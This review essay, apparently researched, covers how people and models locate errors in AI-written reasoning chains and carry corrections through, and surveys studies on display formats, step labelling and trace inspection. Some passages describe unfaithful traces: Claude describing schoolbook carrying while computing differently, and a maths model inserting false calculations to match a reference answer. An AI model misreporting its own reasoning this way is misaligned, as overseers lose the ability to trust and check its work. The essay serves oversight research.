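# Finding errors in AI-built reasoning chains and carrying corrections through to what depends on them

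## Reasoning chains, root errors and inherited errors

A reasoning chain is an argument written as a sequence of steps, in which later steps use the results of earlier ones. Examples include long division on paper, a budget, a mathematical proof and a plan for moving an office. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now write many such chains, some on subjects where few people could have written the argument themselves.

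If one step in a reasoning chain is wrong, anything that relies on it may be wrong too. A person who has to rely on the chain needs to know whether they can find the faulty step, and whether the right later steps change once somebody fixes it. These tasks require different knowledge, and a reader can be good at finding faults but poor at carrying corrections through. To find a fault, the reader checks whether a step follows from what it relies on. To carry a correction through, the reader has to find whatever relies on the corrected step, which may be scattered over many pages.

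### A concert budget

Suppose a language model has to estimate the profit from a concert. The hall has 12 rows of 15 chairs, which makes 180 chairs. Staff take 30, leaving 150 for sale at $8 each, which brings in $1,200. The organisers hire all 180 chairs at $2 each, for $360, so the profit is $840. On a separate line, the model calculates the parking income as $200, from 40 cars at $5 each.

A premise is anything a step relies on. It can be a given fact (the $8 ticket), an assumption (that every seat sells, which the budget never states) or an earlier step. Drawing an arrow from each premise to every step that uses it produces a dependency graph. In the budget, two arrows leave the chair count, one to the seats for sale and one to the hire cost, and the two paths meet at the profit. No arrow joins the chair count to the parking.

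In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) gave a stricter definition for mathematical solutions, covering only earlier steps. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader can verify it, so removing any one of them leaves the step unverifiable. By that test, the chair count is a premise of the hire cost, but the ticket revenue, which comes between them on the page, is not.

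Now suppose the first product is miscalculated as 170, but every step after it is done correctly. The last column of the table shows what happens if someone then corrects only some of the wrong values.

| Step | Worked out from | Correct | First product wrong | Half corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chairs | 12 × 15 | 180 | 170 | 180 |
| 2. Seats for sale | step 1 − 30 | 150 | 140 | 150 |
| 3. Ticket revenue | step 2 × $8 | $1,200 | $1,120 | $1,200 |
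| 4. Hire cost | step 1 × $2 | $360 | $340 | $340 |
| 5. Profit | step 3 − step 4 | $840 | $780 | $860 |
| 6. Parking | 40 × $5 | $200 | $200 | $200 |

The 170 is a root error, meaning a step that is wrong even if its premises are taken as correct. The figures 140, $1,120, $340 and $780 are inherited errors, which follow correctly from their premises but are wrong because a premise is wrong. A reader who only checks whether each line follows from its inputs will object to one line out of six, while a reader who compares each figure with its true value will object to five, all because of the same mistake.

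Mukherjee and colleagues call the two kinds "native" and "accumulation" errors, and they count an otherwise sound step as an accumulation error if any of its premises is incorrect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a set of labelled reasoning steps about sound recordings, instead marks a later step as correct if it merely restates the earlier mistake, and as wrong only if it uses the mistake. If a model falsely reports a dog's bark and then picks its answer because of the bark, the second step gets the same error label as the first. Some cases are awkward under any convention. If the budget had included the remark that the hall seats more than 100 people, the remark would be true even though it rested on a false count. It would need to be rechecked after the repair and then left unchanged.

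### Knowing that something is wrong, and knowing where

A treasurer who remembers that the same concert made $840 last year will immediately suspect that $780 is wrong. This is detection, which means judging that a chain contains an error somewhere. Localisation means naming the step where the error first enters, and the final figure gives little help with that. The profit is $60 too low, but no line of the budget is off by $60, because the ten missing chairs reduced the revenue by $80 and the hire bill by $20.

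In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool for inspecting AI reasoning. They gave participants both tasks separately and added a third, explaining why the error happened. Experimenters who want to score such skills often put a mistake, called an injected error, into the chain themselves so that they know exactly where it is.

Sometimes an error in the reasoning doesn't show in the answer. Suppose the model had written 170 on the first line and then, by a second slip, carried on with 180. The profit would come out at $840 and the treasurer would be satisfied. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats this as the most important case for anyone overseeing AI systems, because the error can't be detected from the answer alone.

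Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often correct answers come with invalid solutions in a small, controlled setting. They trained language models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on machine-generated school arithmetic problems. The generator keeps each problem's dependency graph, so a program can check whether each written step uses only quantities already defined, uses the ones the graph prescribes, and gets the arithmetic right. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution, though the rate may not carry over to large models. More than half of the invalid solutions had no arithmetic or formal errors, and only comparison with the graph exposed them. In one problem, a salt marsh holds 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A solution that uses the manatee count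 where it needs the gland count still gets the right answer. But if someone later revises the gland count, the total will not change when it should.

### What a correction should reach

Propagating a correction means revising every conclusion that relied on the corrected step, and no others. Once 180 is restored to the first line of the budget, four later figures must change. Suppose the person making the correction follows only one of the two arrows, updating the seats for sale and the revenue but overlooking the hire cost. The profit becomes $1,200 less $340, or $860, which is neither the old answer nor the right one. It is closer to the right answer than $780 was, but perhaps more dangerous, because everyone now believes the error is gone.

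The half-finished repair also turns the hire cost from an inherited error into a root error. While the first line read 170, the $340 followed from it, and a line-by-line check would have passed it. Once the first line reads 180, the $340 no longer follows from anything, and the error sits in a part of the chain that nobody had reason to suspect.

Revising too much is the opposite failure. The parking line comes after the chair count on the page, so a person who discards everything below the first mistake and asks the model to continue from there also discards the parking. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that much earlier work on grading AI solutions similarly discarded all the steps after the first mistake. The $200 for parking does not depend on the number of chairs, so it must not change. If the model works it out again, it will at best get the same figure and at worst replace it with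 a wrong one, on the grounds that a fuller hall means more cars.

The parking income stays the same because the model took 40 cars as given. If it had estimated the cars from the seats sold, the graph would contain an arrow from seats to cars, and the parking income would have to be recalculated. A fuller hall may bring more cars, but a dependency graph records only what the argument uses, which may leave out real connections. A person can fairly criticise the argument for such an omission, but that objection is separate from the correction of 170 to 180. Keeping track of the arrows by hand is tedious, and some classical AI programs, known as truth maintenance systems, store them so that a computer can retract a premise cleanly.

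### Reasoning traces

Much of what people have to check is far less tidy than the budget. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) defines a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, as everything a language model writes before its final answer. That includes plans, second thoughts and abandoned attempts as well as the steps that contributed to the answer. Chen and colleagues split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences, about 156 per trace, and found that only 1,171 made a checkable claim. Someone drawing the dependency graph of such a text must first decide which sentences are steps, and then how to handle claims that the model later took back.

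People outside the company that runs a model may never see the full trace. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, Anthropic's interface can return the raw text, a summary or only a signature, while OpenAI's reasoning models return summaries. Google shows the full text in its own console but passes only a signed token to other programs. A summary of the concert budget might well give the profit and omit the line with the 170.

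Even the full text may not record everything that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the model Claude's internal processing as it added two numbers, and found one path estimating the size of the sum while another determined the last digit. When asked for its method, Claude described carrying the one, as schools teach it. Puduppully and colleagues showed more starkly that a text can accompany a right answer without being a derivation of it. They trained models on solutions that belonged to other problems. On problems no longer than those in training, these models still answered 82% correctly, without writing a single valid solution. Short problems raised that average considerably, and accuracy fell to about 20% on the longest problems in this range.

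A model's "reasoning" can mean the steps it writes or the computation behind them, and researchers draw graphs of both. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) maps how influence flows inside a model as it writes each step, which requires full access to the model. A dependency graph links the written steps to one another, and a reader can draw it from the text. Changing a written step may not change the computation that produced the answer.

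### Lean, and work that nobody has read

Lean is a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every formal step follows from earlier ones. Its core, which the Lean reference manual calls the kernel, is a small program that only checks proofs. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to do that.

The last point matters in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code and found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem (post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

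Within those limits, Lean deals with both questions about a chain. It reports an error at any step that does not follow, and when someone changes an intermediate result, rebuilding the project rechecks the proofs that use it. People can therefore trust an argument that no one has followed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Several independent checkers had accepted the proof, and two tools had confirmed that it proves the intended statement. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no human has read the code through, and quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even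 know why the theorem is true".

Most AI work comes with no such certificate. Even in OpenAI's release of 722 papers, more than half had no Lean code, going by the figures in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and nobody writes business plans or medical recommendations in Lean. People have to check this work, and increasingly they could not have produced it themselves. Seeing the reasoning may not be enough for them. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes two ways a monitor can fail: the trace may misrepresent what the model did, or the task may be too hard for whoever is checking, which a more faithful trace would not fix.

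Corrections make such a reader's position harder. Someone who wrote an argument usually remembers which steps depend on which, and can go straight to the places that need attention when a step turns out to be wrong. An overseer who did not write the argument, and could not have, lacks that memory. If the AI system reports that it has fixed the mistake, the overseer must check the repair too, with no more expertise than before. Anyone can redo the sum in a six-line budget and see that $860 is wrong. But when the argument runs to several hundred pages, the overseer needs another way to find out whether the repair changed everything that depended on the error, like the hire cost, and left alone what didn't, like the parking.

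## Students checking arithmetic solutions in four display formats

The layout of a reasoning chain may affect how easily a reader finds the faulty step. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, using short arithmetic solutions with injected errors. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and dropped four who averaged under 20 seconds or over 400 seconds per problem, leaving 125. All of them had completed at least one mathematics course beyond high school.

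The problems came from GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. One asks for the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, made of 6-inch tiles. Each student checked ten solutions of four to seven steps in a classroom with no time limit. They marked each solution correct or incorrect, and if they marked it incorrect, they also typed in the step where it went wrong.

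One of the ten solutions was correct. The other nine each contained a different type of error: a miscalculation, a miscount, a number that doesn't match the problem, a step that contradicts an earlier one, a missing step, an invented fact, a wrong unit conversion, a wrong operation (such as adding instead of multiplying) or a wrong formula.

### What each display let the students do

The experimenters randomly assigned each student to one of four displays, with about 31 students per display. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all four versions of each solution from the same tagged text, and fixed templates kept the layout consistent. This was meant to change the presentation without changing the argument.

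The plain-text display gives the problem, the steps as ordinary paragraphs and the final answer. A student can only read it.

The interactive text display shows the problem and a short summary of its quantities on the left of the screen, and the solution on the right, one step at a time, with buttons for moving forward and back. Each quantity keeps the same colour wherever it appears, so a student can quickly check whether the 20 in a later step is the number of tiles or something else.

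The pseudo-code display keeps the split screen and the colours but shows each step as a line of a simple program. For the bathroom, one line might set the width to 10 × 6 ÷ 12 feet. The student can step through the lines as a programmer does when debugging, while a panel shows the current value of every variable.

The graph display runs from left to right, with quantities as boxes, operations as arrows, and some text underneath. In the bathroom problem, arrows would lead from the tile counts and the tile size to the two side lengths, and from those to the area. The student can reveal this small dependency graph step by step.

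| Display | Detection | Localisation | Mean time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students detected and localised errors better with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, and the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Detection did not differ significantly among the interactive displays, and Zhou and colleagues report no such comparison for localisation.

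### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

The detection scores have a serious problem because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who pressed "incorrect" every time without reading anything would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups. For the same reason, a display that merely made students more suspicious would also have raised their scores.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance but argue that a balanced test with all nine error types would have needed 18 problems, which would have tired students. They could have kept to ten problems by giving each student five correct solutions and five of the nine error types, rotated across students. Their design produced only about 31 judgements of a correct solution per display, far too few to tell whether any display made students find fault with correct solutions.

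Localisation is more informative than detection because a student can't score well just by marking every solution as incorrect. A student who did that and then picked a step at random would be right between one time in seven and one time in four. Plain-text readers did far better than that, and graph readers did better still. Graph readers also led plain-text readers by more in localisation (19 percentage points) than in detection (12 points).

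It is unclear whether the localisation percentages cover all the faulty solutions or only those that a student had already marked as incorrect. In the second case, the plain-text group would have found the faulty step in only about half of all faulty solutions, and the graph group in nearly three-quarters. The graph group would still have done better, but every group's success rate would be lower.

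Zhou and colleagues used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and compares the ranks between groups, to check whether the four groups differed. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12, p = 0.004, for detection, localisation and time. Three different outcomes would almost never produce the same statistic to two decimal places, so at least two of these results are probably copying errors.

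This matters less for detection and localisation, because the comparisons between pairs of displays have their own p-values. The graph's advantage over plain text is fairly secure (p = 0.003 for detection and below 0.001 for localisation). The advantage of interactive text is much less secure, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

According to the abstract, the interactive displays led to faster responses, but response times did not differ significantly between any two displays. The fastest and slowest averages are seven seconds apart, while the standard deviation within each group is around 40 seconds. Overall, the results suggest that students who used the graph were more accurate and took about as long as the others.

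### Which errors, and which features

An appendix breaks detection down by error type. The four displays did not differ significantly for any of the nine types, although students usually scored higher with the interactive ones. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit extends across different kinds of error, which is possible but can't be established from these data. Each student saw one example of each type, so each comparison rests on about 31 yes-or-no answers per display and could miss even a sizeable difference.

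This is unfortunate, because the breakdown could have helped explain why the graph helps. If it helps because of the arrows, it should help most when a step uses the wrong quantity or contradicts an earlier one, since the reader can follow the arrow back, and least with a plain miscalculation, since the reader can check the sum on its own.

The overall scores don't isolate the effect of the arrows either. Besides arrows, the graph display has a summary of the problem, a split screen, consistent colours and buttons that reveal one step at a time, all of which plain text lacks. Interactive text is a better comparison because it has these features but no arrows. In localisation, interactive text scored 13 points higher than plain text, and the graph scored 19 points higher. The six-point difference between the graph and interactive text may be due to the arrows or to chance.

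The students' ratings don't settle the question. In the graph group, 85% gave a neutral or positive rating to each of the split screen, the summary and the colours. The step-by-step presentation got the highest share, at 97%, but the interactive text had that feature too.

A graph also shows which later quantities use a faulty one, which a reader needs to know to carry a correction through. The study did not test this use. Students only had to name the faulty step, without correcting it or saying which later figures would change. Chen and colleagues' tool for inspecting AI reasoning, by contrast, marks the steps that inherit an error.

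Finally, the problems were easy for the people checking them. GSM8K is meant for schoolchildren, and the participants were undergraduates who had studied more mathematics than school requires. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice by comparing the students to code reviewers, who check someone else's program. The comparison is reasonable, but a student can also work out the area of a bathroom in a minute and see where the solution differs from their own. An overseer who could not have produced the argument cannot check it this way.

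### A comparison in which plain steps did best

A more recent study, *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), seems to point the other way. It compared six ways of writing out a solution, and ordinary step-by-step text gave the best results. The 50 participants were students at the authors' university, and the problems covered school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles. GPT-5 wrote every solution, and the experimenters then added a single wrong calculation or false premise to some of them.

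The formats included plain steps, a plan followed by its execution, a series of sub-questions, and a general template applied to the problem. There was also a direct answer, written without any instruction to reason, and a set of several attempts with a majority vote. In the table, a false alarm means a student objected to a solution with no injected error. The localisation column covers only the faulty solutions in which the student picked out a step as wrong.

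| Format | False alarms | Localisation | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Sub-questions | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Plan, then execution | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Template | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 |
| Several attempts | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred the planned format although they did better with plain steps. The evidence for that preference is thin, since the planned format won the vote by 13 people to 11. The difference in false alarms rests on three judgements. The difference in locating errors is more convincing. Students who picked a step were nearly always right with plain steps, but only a little over half the time with a plan.

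Plain text came last in one study and first in the other. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the argument the same and changed its layout on screen. Lim and colleagues had the model write a different text for each format, and none of their formats used arrows or colour-coded quantities. Their planned solutions added structure only through extra sentences describing it.

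Those additional sentences could easily make an error harder to locate. If a plan includes a mistaken idea and a later step carries it out, the mistake appears twice, and a student who points to the later step has found an inherited error instead of the root error. Lim and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would allow both results to be true, since describing an argument's structure in words may hinder readers even if drawing it helps.

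The difference in task also helps explain why plain text scored so much higher here, with 95.5% localisation against 66.1%. These solutions were shorter, averaging just under four steps, and had two kinds of error instead of nine. More importantly, each student saw the same problem in all six formats in turn, so by the third or fourth version they must often have known the right answer. The 95.5% also excludes faulty solutions that students had accepted. Counting those as failures lowers the plain-text score to 21 out of 24, or 87.5%.

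The newer study does have a reasonable number of sound solutions. Students objected to about one in five of them when the text came as sub-questions or as a plan. A reader who raises false alarms at that rate will waste time on good steps and may even change them. The four-display experiment could hardly have revealed this problem, because it gave each student only one sound solution.

### Flawed reasons for a right answer

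Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, asked 68 people online whether they would accept a model's answers to simple factual questions. The reasoning shown with an answer was sometimes sound and sometimes deliberately flawed. In their published example, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California and then notes that the city is on the Atlantic.

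Participants accepted 94% of the answers that came with sound reasoning and 86% of those that came with flawed reasoning. They may still have noticed the flaws, since someone who knows where Miami is can spot the mistake about California and rightly accept the answer. In the arithmetic experiment, the same person would have had to mark the solution as incorrect and name the step about California. The acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people locate errors. Sun and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning seemed correct, but they don't report the replies, which would have been more useful here.

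They also varied whether the last sentence of the reasoning expressed certainty or hesitation. People accepted 96% of answers when it was confident and 84% when it was hesitant. This 12-point difference is larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning, even though the sentence contained no evidence about Miami.

The results appear to conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues on one point, since presentation made no significant difference in this study. But the study varied only when the reasoning appeared: immediately, after a short delay or at the press of a button. Several participants asked for reasoning in separate steps, and one valued seeing the working "because then I could see where the bad information was coming from".

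### Problems that readers could not easily check

The students checking school arithmetic could do the calculations themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tried to prevent this by giving high-school graduates questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges, together with a model's answers. They paid participants a small bonus for each correct judgement. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, so someone who always said "incorrect" would score only 50%.

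People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones, which is not much better than chance. Those who could also read the model's full reasoning trace accepted 75.0% of the right answers but still 54.0% of the wrong ones. The trace helped people recognise right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones, which is what someone looking for errors needs to do. Palod and colleagues describe traces as persuading people regardless of correctness, which is slightly harsher than their figures support.

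People accepted the fewest wrong answers when the display gave arguments both for and against the model's answer, but they still accepted 46.9% of them. The improvement was about seven judgements in a hundred, and each group had only 25 people.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a much larger experiment with 559 participants. People had to solve ten logic problems modelled on the US law school admission test with a chatbot's help, rather than judge a model's answers. The experimenters chose problems on which the chatbot was right half the time. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and a third saw its full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to reveal the answer.

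| What participants saw | Problems solved (of 10) | Their own estimate | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

Every group thought it had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group did worst and overestimated itself the most, by 2.44 problems, but the reason is unclear. The other two groups saw output from GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its full traces, so Fernandes and colleagues took the traces from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models solved the same number of the ten problems, but they may write very differently, and only the full-trace group had to press a button to get the answer. Compared with bare answers, summaries raised trust without improving scores. This comparison is easier to interpret because the same model produced both.

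Zhou and colleagues may still be right about the graph. All of their students saw the reasoning, so the experiment compared ways of showing it and didn't test whether showing it is better than hiding it. The conflict is with their broader claim that interactive displays encourage people to rely on AI to the right degree. They didn't measure trust, and when nine solutions out of ten are wrong, any increase in distrust looks like good judgement. The experiments with more right answers give much less reason for optimism.

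The form of the text may also account for some of the difference. The arithmetic solutions were short and tidy, even in plain text, whereas the full traces in these two experiments were a model's raw output. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated raw traces from DeepSeek's R1, the model that Palod and colleagues used, as harder to understand and more tiring than summaries of them. One participant in the logic experiment called the chatbot's responses "so incredibly long".

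The evidence is mixed on whether difficulty explains the rest, and whether seeing the steps helps only people who could have solved the problem themselves. When people in the entrance-exam study said they had no idea how to solve a problem, those with a trace judged 58.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those without one. When they said they already knew the answer, those with a trace were less accurate (63.6%) than those without one (80.0%). This second comparison may rest on few responses, since the problems were chosen to be too hard. No experiment here varied both the difficulty of the problems and the layout of the reasoning, so nobody knows whether the graph's advantage would hold for problems the reader cannot solve.

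People shown the same display also used the reasoning in very different ways. In the full-trace group of the logic experiment, about 35% described using the chatbot mainly as a source of answers, with little checking of their own. About 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the chatbot's. Undergraduates can do the same with a simple arithmetic problem, such as finding the area of a bathroom floor.

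## Marking where an error starts and which steps inherit it

Experimenters know which step is wrong when they inject the error themselves, but when a model makes its own mistakes, someone has to read the solution and label its steps. Researchers then use those labels as the answer key for testing people and machines. The steps after the first mistake are usually the hard ones to label. In the concert budget with 170 chairs, the $340 hire cost was multiplied correctly from a wrong number, so two careful annotators could give it opposite labels.

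Zhao and colleagues encountered this while preparing data for their study of a model's internal computation. Four of them labelled about 700 steps from solutions to logic and arithmetic expressions, with at least two people on each step. They agreed 87.3% of the time, but most steps are correct, so two people who nearly always say "correct" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The vast majority of the disagreements concerned steps that came after an initial mistake.

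In one solution, the model had to evaluate an expression that reduces to *not (A or B)*, where A is false and B is true. It dropped a pair of brackets, which changed the expression to *(not A) or B*. Its later calculations were correct for the new expression, but its answer was "true" instead of "false". Zhao and colleagues saw no clear way to label those later lines, so they kept each solution only up to its first wrong step.

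### Labels for the steps after the first mistake

OpenAI had already settled on something similar for PRM800K, a set of human-labelled maths solutions used to train models to score individual steps. According to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers marked a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, as positive if it also made progress, and as negative otherwise. They could see the right final answer but not a worked solution, since a worked solution might have biased them towards one route.

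In the first phase of the project, the solution continued from a step that the labeller had approved. Many solutions then added sensible remarks without making progress, or kept producing bad steps that needed constant supervision. In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

*ProcessBench* (2024), a test set of 3,400 maths solutions, also marks only the earliest error in each solution, or records that there is none. Three annotators checked each solution, and a fourth and fifth were added if the first three disagreed. On school arithmetic, the first three agreed on 95.9% of the correct solutions but only 66.7% of the faulty ones. On the hardest set of problems, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. These percentages exclude solutions on which no three annotators ever agreed, so actual agreement may have been lower.

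Among solutions with correct final answers, the annotators also found faulty steps in 3.5% of those for school arithmetic and 51.8% of those for the hardest set, so a right answer to a difficult problem was very weak evidence that the steps were sound.

Annotators can also disagree about the first error because they require different amounts of justification. *LeanPRM* (2026), a system that checks written steps by translating them into Lean, marks the first step that lacks a justification. *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training went on, the number of *LeanPRM*'s flags that fell before the official first error rose from 158 to 379. Its developers suspect that the different conventions explain most of the discrepancy but haven't tested this. The concert budget also lacks a justification, even when all its figures are right,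 because its ticket revenue depends on every seat selling and that assumption isn't written down.

Researchers still use *ProcessBench*, and its scoring is sensible. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains that a model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same verdict. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) report that a small maths model accepted every correct school arithmetic solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, so it scored 26.8 out of 100.

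Marking only where an error starts doesn't show which later steps it affects. Some training methods need a label for every step, and *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a blunt way to assign them, labeling everything before the first significant error correct and everything after it incorrect. Jia and colleagues give a better argument for treating the later steps as a block. They consider it ill-defined to call a step correct or incorrect once it has inherited an error, so they label the whole solution up to each point instead. If the solution up to one point contains an error, so does the solution up to any later point.

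*AudioProcessBench* separates the later steps and gives an inherited error the same type as its source. Its annotators also ignore a false claim if no later step uses it to reach the answer and the answer doesn't repeat it. If the model had miscalculated the parking income as $250 and the question asked only for the profit, an annotator following this rule would mark the parking line as correct. The rule is reasonable for explaining how an answer went wrong, but unhelpful to an organiser who later needs the parking figure.

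Two reviewers who checked 200 of the benchmark's traces agreed on more than 95% of the error positions. This is much higher than the agreement on *ProcessBench*, but the traces were probably the easy ones, because two AI annotators had already agreed about every step in them.

The table applies the rules to the budget in which the first product is wrong and everything after it follows correctly.

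| Rule | Chair count of 170 | Seats, revenue, hire cost, profit | Parking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Discard everything after it | Wrong | Deleted | Deleted |
| Mark everything after it as wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Label inherited errors by their source | Wrong | Wrong, with the same error type | Correct |

Every rule locates the root error, but only labelling by source distinguishes the figures that need correcting from the parking income, which doesn't. The distinction matters even more for plans and instructions, where a later step may be unrelated to an earlier one. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols, explicitly avoids treating every unchanged step after an error as wrong.

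*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a complaint. A language model assigns a role to each relevant step in the record of a software agent's actions. If the treasurer objected to the $780 profit, the chair count would be the error's origin, the seats, revenue and hire cost would propagate it, and the profit would be its manifestation. Another role covers an action that the agent should have taken but didn't. Such omissions are hard to mark under the other rules, because an annotator can only label steps that exist.

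### Mistakes that the model takes back

Long reasoning traces often contain mistakes that the model later corrects. For example, a model might calculate 12 × 15 as 170 chairs, work out the profit from that number, then correct the product to 180 and redo every affected line. An annotator who stops at the first error would mark this trace as faulty even though its final argument is sound.

In an appendix, Jia and colleagues propose judging only the statements the model hasn't retracted. A person or program draws the trace as a dependency graph, removes the retracted statements and checks the rest. The argument contains an error if any remaining statement is false or doesn't follow from the statements it rests on. A drop in the estimated probability of error from one step to the next would suggest that the model had improved its argument.

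This rule would catch the half-finished repair of the budget, because a hire cost of $340 doesn't follow from 180 chairs. An annotator who stopped labelling at 170 wouldn't have reached the repair.

Jia and colleagues describe this as a conceptual extension and did not test it. It also shifts much of the difficulty to drawing the graph. Model output rarely includes a full list of what a correction withdraws. For example, "wait, that should be 180" doesn't include the hire cost, so whoever draws the graph has to know that the hire cost depended on the old figure.

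### How models look for the first error

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six language models to name the first wrong step in faulty PRM800K solutions averaging 13.3 steps. The best model got 42.5% right, or 49.7% when given a correct reference solution. Random guessing would have scored 9.5%. The models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do, but some of the mistakes are still instructive.

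When the error was a misunderstanding of the question, the models tended to place it much later than it occurred, probably because a misreading can look harmless until a later step uses it. The models' ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to their ability to find the error in someone else's solution.

Srivatsa and colleagues also tried having each model rewrite the faulty solution, with as few changes as possible, before looking for the error. This helped most of the models, but one specialised maths model went wrong on a problem about ages. In the problem, Matt will be twice James's age in five years, when James will be 35. The student had reversed this, making James twice Matt's age. The model's rewrite kept the reversed relation, then added several false calculations further down until Matt's present age came out at 65, as in the reference solution. The same model solved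 the problem correctly when given only the problem.

Models may also find it harder to judge their own reasoning. On *AudioProcessBench*, the strongest open models did worse on their own reasoning than on other models', so it would be unwise to rely only on the model that made a mistake to find it.

### Checking a step against its premises

Mukherjee and colleagues have a model identify what each step of a solution relies on before looking for errors. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain, or PARC. The model sees the question, the solution so far and the next step, then lists the premises that the next step relies on directly. These can be earlier steps or the question itself. Chen and colleagues adapted a prompt from this method that also requires the model to give a reason for each premise.

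A checker can then judge each step against those premises alone. To check the hire cost, it needs only the count of 170 chairs and the price of $2 per chair, and the answer of $340 follows from them. The step still counts as an inherited error because one of those premises is wrong.

This lets annotators check a step's reasoning without also having to judge whether its result is correct. They can clearly answer whether $340 follows from 170 chairs by looking at that step alone. The graph supplies the information about earlier steps that they need to tell whether $340 is the right hire cost.

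The method depends on finding the right premises. Chen and colleagues cite a recall of 90% from the original work, meaning that models found nine out of ten premise links. If each link had an independent 10% chance of being missed, a single path of ten links would be found in full only about a third of the time. Real arguments often have several routes between two steps, so the damage may be smaller, but a long trace has many links where the method could lose track of an error.

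Suppose the model leaves out the arrow from the chair count to the hire cost. If the line reads "170 × $2 = $340", a checker can still confirm the multiplication and pass the line. The profit will still carry a warning, because the error also reaches it through the ticket revenue, so the graph may look complete. But a person who corrects the chair count and follows the arrows will miss the hire cost and get the wrong profit, $860. If the model instead added an arrow from the chair count to the parking, they would recheck the parking figure even though it doesn't depend on the chair count.

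### Drawing how an error spreads

Chen and colleagues built a tool, ReasonDiag, that applies this idea to traces of a hundred steps or more. They first looked for experienced users of reasoning models and surveyed nine online, asking them to find and explain the errors in an example trace. Eight said they sometimes or often review such traces, though less experienced users may do so less often.

Several readers found the trace too long and repetitive. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to premises when the model doubled back or corrected itself. One reader started by judging the overall plan, another started with the key assumptions and results, and a third started by looking for passages where the model kept repeating itself.

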